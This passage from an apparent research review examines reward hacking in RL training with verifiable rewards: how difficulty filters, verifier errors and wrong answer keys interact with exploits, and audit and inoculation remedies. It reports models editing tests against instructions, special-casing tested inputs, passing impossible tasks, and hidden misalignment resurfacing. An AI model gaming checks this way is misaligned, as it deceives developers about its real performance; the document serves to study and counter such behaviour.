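Filtering also counteracts the exploit by limiting how long training directly rewards it. As the model learns the exploit, the pass rate of the 50 unsolvable prompts climbs from 40% towards 100%. The 0.3 to 0.7 band drops most of these prompts once their pass rate exceeds 70%, and even the widest filter drops them when every attempt passes. But the model still uses the exploit afterwards, and the training record lists the 50 unsolvable problems as mastered.

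*ReNCE* permanently removes prompts with a pass rate above 0.8 to save attempts. If an exploit raised a prompt's pass rate above that limit, the prompt would stay out of training until someone restored it, even if the verifier had been repaired.

The exploit may also work on other prompts. If it sometimes succeeds on the 500 prompts that the model could never solve, those prompts enter the batch too. Of the 700 prompts that now have middling pass rates, 550 (79%) would pass only through the exploit. The exploit would become more common quickly on these prompts because there are no right answers to reduce its advantage. In a group of 16 answers, one accepted exploit gets an advantage of +3.87 if the other 15 fail, but only +0.88 if eight of the others are right.

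If the exploit eventually works every time on every prompt, the filter will leave almost no prompts for a batch. A sudden rise in the number of prompts that always pass could therefore indicate an exploit, although rapid progress on the real task would cause the same rise.

These effects follow from the filter's rules. Existing studies test parts of the argument, but no published experiment appears to compare filtered and unfiltered training on a set with known exploitable prompts.

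### Task order and the start of hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how training choices affect when reward hacking takes over. Their main problem set had 992 programming problems and a loophole that let the model replace the tests. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

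They also built a simulator that tracks each prompt's chances of producing a correct answer, a hack or some other failure. After each simulated batch, it adjusts these chances for all prompts, including those outside the batch. After they fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight untried training set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%.

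Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four hand-designed prompt orders, then tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. Hack-free accuracy, measured before the onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. This delay in hacking is large, but it helps only if training stops before hacking begins.

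Hacking began earlier when training started with the easiest prompts than it did under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts until late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the exploit. Hacking also began earlier with more attempts per prompt, probably because a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

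Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models learned to reward hack in every unmonitored run on a hard set of programming problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. This fits Deng and colleagues' explanation, because a model training on an easier set can keep solving problems honestly throughout training, whereas an easy-first order uses up the easy problems early.

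An online filter might help in the same way by ensuring that every batch includes problems the model can sometimes solve. It might also do harm by replacing mastered problems with harder ones that the model can pass only by exploiting the verifier. Deng and colleagues fixed the problem order using pass rates measured before training, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

Difficulty can also affect hacking without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with built-in loopholes, each at five difficulty levels. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games, though each combination had only ten attempts.

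### Which verifier errors a filter lets through

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. The table gives some of the error rates from the survey. The studies used different data, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
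| Reward model, mathematics with synthetic errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |

Rule-based checkers often reject a correct answer because of its format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that they do this more often as the model being trained gets stronger. Language-model verifiers were more accurate on fixed test sets but easier to hack during training.

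A filter handles false rejections fairly well. If the checker rejects every right answer to a prompt, the pass rate is 0 and the filter drops the prompt. The model loses a useful problem but doesn't learn a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the errors on eight attempts at the same prompt, so false rejections tend to affect whole groups of attempts. Part of that correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between prompts.

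Random errors have a different effect. If the verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of right ones at random, then:

observed pass rate = f + (1 − f − r) × true pass rate

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (f) and rejects 20% of correct ones (r), a prompt that the model never solves has an observed pass rate of 10%, and one that it always solves has 80%. With groups of 16 answers, a filter that drops only groups where all answers pass or all fail would still keep about 81% of the never-solved groups and 97% of the always-solved ones. A filter that keeps only groups with observed pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 would keep about 2% and 20%, respectively.

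Random acceptance doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so the model can't learn to cause it. A never-solved prompt then stays at 10% and keeps using up attempts, but its updates average out to zero. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy. In one experiment they describe, the verifier reversed its rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without errors.

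Verifier errors that the model can trigger do much more damage. In a controlled arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a clean verifier. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger, multiplied by the trigger's advantage over the model's other answers.

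The verifier's average error rate can therefore be misleading. In another study in the survey, a judge accepted certain generic openings, and 94% of the model's outputs eventually consisted of one such phrase. A difficulty filter would have recorded those prompts as mastered.

### Wrong answer keys

A perfect checker still gives the wrong reward if the stored answer is wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between inactive and active wrong stored answers. An inactive one is an answer the model never gives, so every attempt fails and GRPO gets no signal. An active one is an answer the model sometimes gives, so training reinforces it.

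A pass-rate filter drops prompts whose wrong answer keys the model rarely matches, but keeps those whose wrong keys match a mistake the model often makes. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 5% of the time but makes one particular mistake 40% of the time. A filter that keeps problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 would drop this problem if its key were correct, but keep it for training if the key contained the common mistake.

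When a prompt's answer key is wrong and the model never gives the keyed answer, the prompt looks like one of the hardest. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a data filter that discards any problem that a strong model fails in all 16 attempts, because such failures often come from wrong keys. The filter also removes some problems that are simply hard, and it misses wrong keys that the strong model sometimes matches by making the same mistake.

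Inactive keys still hurt performance because they leave fewer problems to learn from. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The model averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks with 10% of the keys replaced by inactive ones, and 36.1% with 50% replaced. They then tried replacing a key with the model's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had remained the most common over time. This raised the average to 44.9% with half the keys wrong.

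The correction depends on the right answer becoming the most common one. If training on an active key first makes the wrong answer the most common, the rule will not change the key. The method's theory assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong one. Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on problems with wrong keys initially rose along with accuracy on the others, because practice on correctly labelled problems carried over. This gives the correction some time to work.

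Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested whether filtering protects against wrong answer keys. Earlier work had reported large gains from training on supposedly wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were right. When they removed these and trained the same model only on wrong keys, it scored 8 to 10 points lower than with correct keys. This was about the same as or worse than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

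Zhu and Kang then made half the answer keys wrong and tried several improved versions of GRPO. Two of these, including DAPO, used dynamic sampling to drop groups in which every answer got the same reward. Neither consistently did better than plain GRPO with the same keys, though Zhu and Kang had thought that dynamic sampling might filter out some of the errors. All the methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean keys.

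This is the closest existing test of a filter with wrong answer keys. The filter didn't solve the problem, but it didn't clearly make it worse, as expected if dropping silent groups leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged. The experiment didn't include a narrow difficulty band, and the methods with filtering also changed other parts of GRPO.

The training rewards show why a narrow band might do worse. They were 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with clean ones, because the wrong answers were mistakes the model already tended to make. A developer looking only at pass rates would have thought the model was learning better from the wrong keys. But after training on them, the model could solve a smaller share of problems at least once in several attempts than the base model could.

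The damage at lower error rates is less certain. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of the answer keys wrong and found no harmless error rate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the false key and found that, with up to 30% of keys wrong, test performance stayed close to that of clean training in most settings. Both results could be consistent with a loss of a point or two. If only errors in the useful groups matter, a set with 5% wrong keys could behave like one with a much higher error rate after the filter removes the silent groups.

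### Passing tasks that have no solution

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built programming tasks like the 50 unsolvable prompts in the example. They made the tests contradict the task's written description, either by altering one expected result or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by violating it.

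The models often passed altered or contradictory tests when working on large, realistic codebases. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when one test result had been altered and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code with special handling for the tested cases.

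These percentages are averages over tasks, so the agents may have passed some tasks every time and others never. The agents could also submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed, which raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so the study doesn't show whether training on such tasks would make cheating more common.

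On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% when told to stop and report a faulty test. On the realistic tasks, giving agents a way to flag a problem and end the attempt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

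A model that is given the option to flag faulty tasks might learn not to use it during RLVR. If the verifier rewards only passing tests, the model gets a reward of 0 for honestly reporting a fault and 1 for a successful exploit. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward correct reports, which requires knowing that the task is faulty.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% across task types. These rates can't be compared directly with those from *ImpossibleBench*, because the tasks were different and *BAITBENCH* relied on judges to identify reward hacking.

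Several studies have tested whether hacking transfers between kinds of tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a number game and found that they also hacked on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and less often on harder LeetCode problems. Gupta and Joshi report that only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. When six models were first trained to imitate example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks, two models began hacking within 100 steps and their performance on the real task collapsed.

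*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) studied whether simple forms of gaming lead to tampering with the reward itself. Wong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models generalize from simple hacks to more complex ones. They also cite an Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that learned hacking can lead to broader misalignment. They note that this study primed its model to hack, which may affect how well the results apply elsewhere. If learned hacking spreads in these ways, dropping an exploited prompt doesn't contain the harm.

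### Training on an exploit with permission

One response to reward hacking is a kind of relabeling. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the flawed answers in the training data but changes the prompts to ask for the flaw. For example, if the data contain code that works only on the tests provided, the training prompts request such code. After training, users prompt the model without this request.

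Suppose that before training, a model writes exploit code 1% of the time when given an ordinary prompt and 60% of the time when asked for it. If there are only two possible answers, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the training answer in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. The push towards the exploit is therefore 0.99 under the ordinary prompt and 0.40 under the explicit request. The model has less to learn under the explicit request because it already writes the exploit most of the time when asked, and what it does learn is tied to a prompt that asks for the exploit.

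Wichers and colleagues found that this reduced the unwanted behaviour in four settings without substantially reducing the abilities they wanted the model to learn. As the calculation would predict, prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training gave better protection against it, so a developer can compare candidate prompts before training. But writing such a prompt requires knowing what kind of exploit to expect.

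In their abstract, Wichers and colleagues present inoculation prompting as a way to train with imperfect oversight and don't link it to hindsight relabeling. The two are similar, though, because both keep the answer and change the prompt to fit it, even if that means asking for a wrong answer. HIR does this with answers that the checker rejected, so that the model can learn from failures, whereas inoculation prompting does it with answers that the checker may have wrongly accepted, so that they have less effect on how the model responds to ordinary requests.

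The same idea could reduce the harm from erased constraints. For the agent that deleted an archive to free disk space, a relabeler could write "free some disk space, and delete the archive if necessary" instead of omitting the archive. The trajectory would satisfy either request, but the one that mentions the archive would teach the model to delete it only with permission.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) propose a related method in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. The model answers one prompt and is then trained on that answer paired with another prompt that permits the exploit. Like other relabeling, this makes the training off-policy.

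Combining recontextualization with a difficulty filter could waste attempts on unsolvable prompts. If recontextualization works, the model doesn't learn to exploit the verifier more often on ordinary prompts, so an unsolvable prompt with a pass rate of 40% stays near 40%, and the filter would keep selecting it.

Inoculation can also hide unwanted behaviour instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that using a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious during fine-tuning on insecure code reduced broader misalignment in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 after this kind of training and found that misaligned answers reappeared under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. Testing with ordinary prompts alone could therefore overstate the protection.

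### Auditing what the filter keeps and drops

More detailed training logs can't solve the problem by themselves. Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell which accepted answers are wrong from only the prompts, answers and verdicts, or anything calculated from them, because this record would be the same if the verifier had accepted only right answers. Finding accepted errors requires outside information about correctness, such as a person checking some of the answers.

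Filtering makes such audits more efficient. In the original example, suppose that the model makes 16 attempts at every prompt and that the honest prompts of medium difficulty have an average pass rate of 50%. The table shows the chance that an audit of 20 randomly chosen accepted answers finds at least one false accept:

| Answers audited | Share that are false accepts | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
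| All accepted answers | 5% | 65% |
| Accepted answers to prompts the filter keeps | 21% | 99% |
| Answers to prompts that always pass, after the model masters the exploit | 14% | 95% |

The last row shows the case where the model passes the verifier every time on all 50 unsolvable prompts, as it does on the 300 it solves honestly. An audit of only the prompts that the filter keeps would miss all 50. A good time to check a prompt is therefore when its pass rate rises above the band, before it is recorded as mastered.

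Audits can also correct training. Moya and colleagues use the labels from audited answers to add a correction to each update. As long as this correction is stronger than the effect of the verifier's rewards, it makes wrong answers that the verifier accepts less likely and right answers more likely. In their language model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend.

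A held-out verifier, which plays no part in training or in choosing prompts, can check far more answers than people can. If the training verifier accepts 40% of the attempts at a prompt and the held-out verifier accepts none, someone should look at the prompt. The two verifiers also need different weaknesses. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against judges that reason before deciding also learned to fool the stronger judge used for evaluation.

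Adding a trusted verifier to training may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten steps let the model recover from milder exploits, but preventing a complete collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

Developers can find some faults before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means running a verifier on many varied inputs to find wrong answers it accepts, and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter version. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar audit that used 16 sampled programs per task, the number many filters already collect. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false accepts.

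A developer could also add tasks known to be impossible, like those in *ImpossibleBench*, to the training prompts, and measure their pass rates without using them in updates. Any accepted answer to these tasks would be a false accept. If false accepts raised a task's pass rate enough for the difficulty filter to select it, the filter might be selecting other prompts for the same reason.
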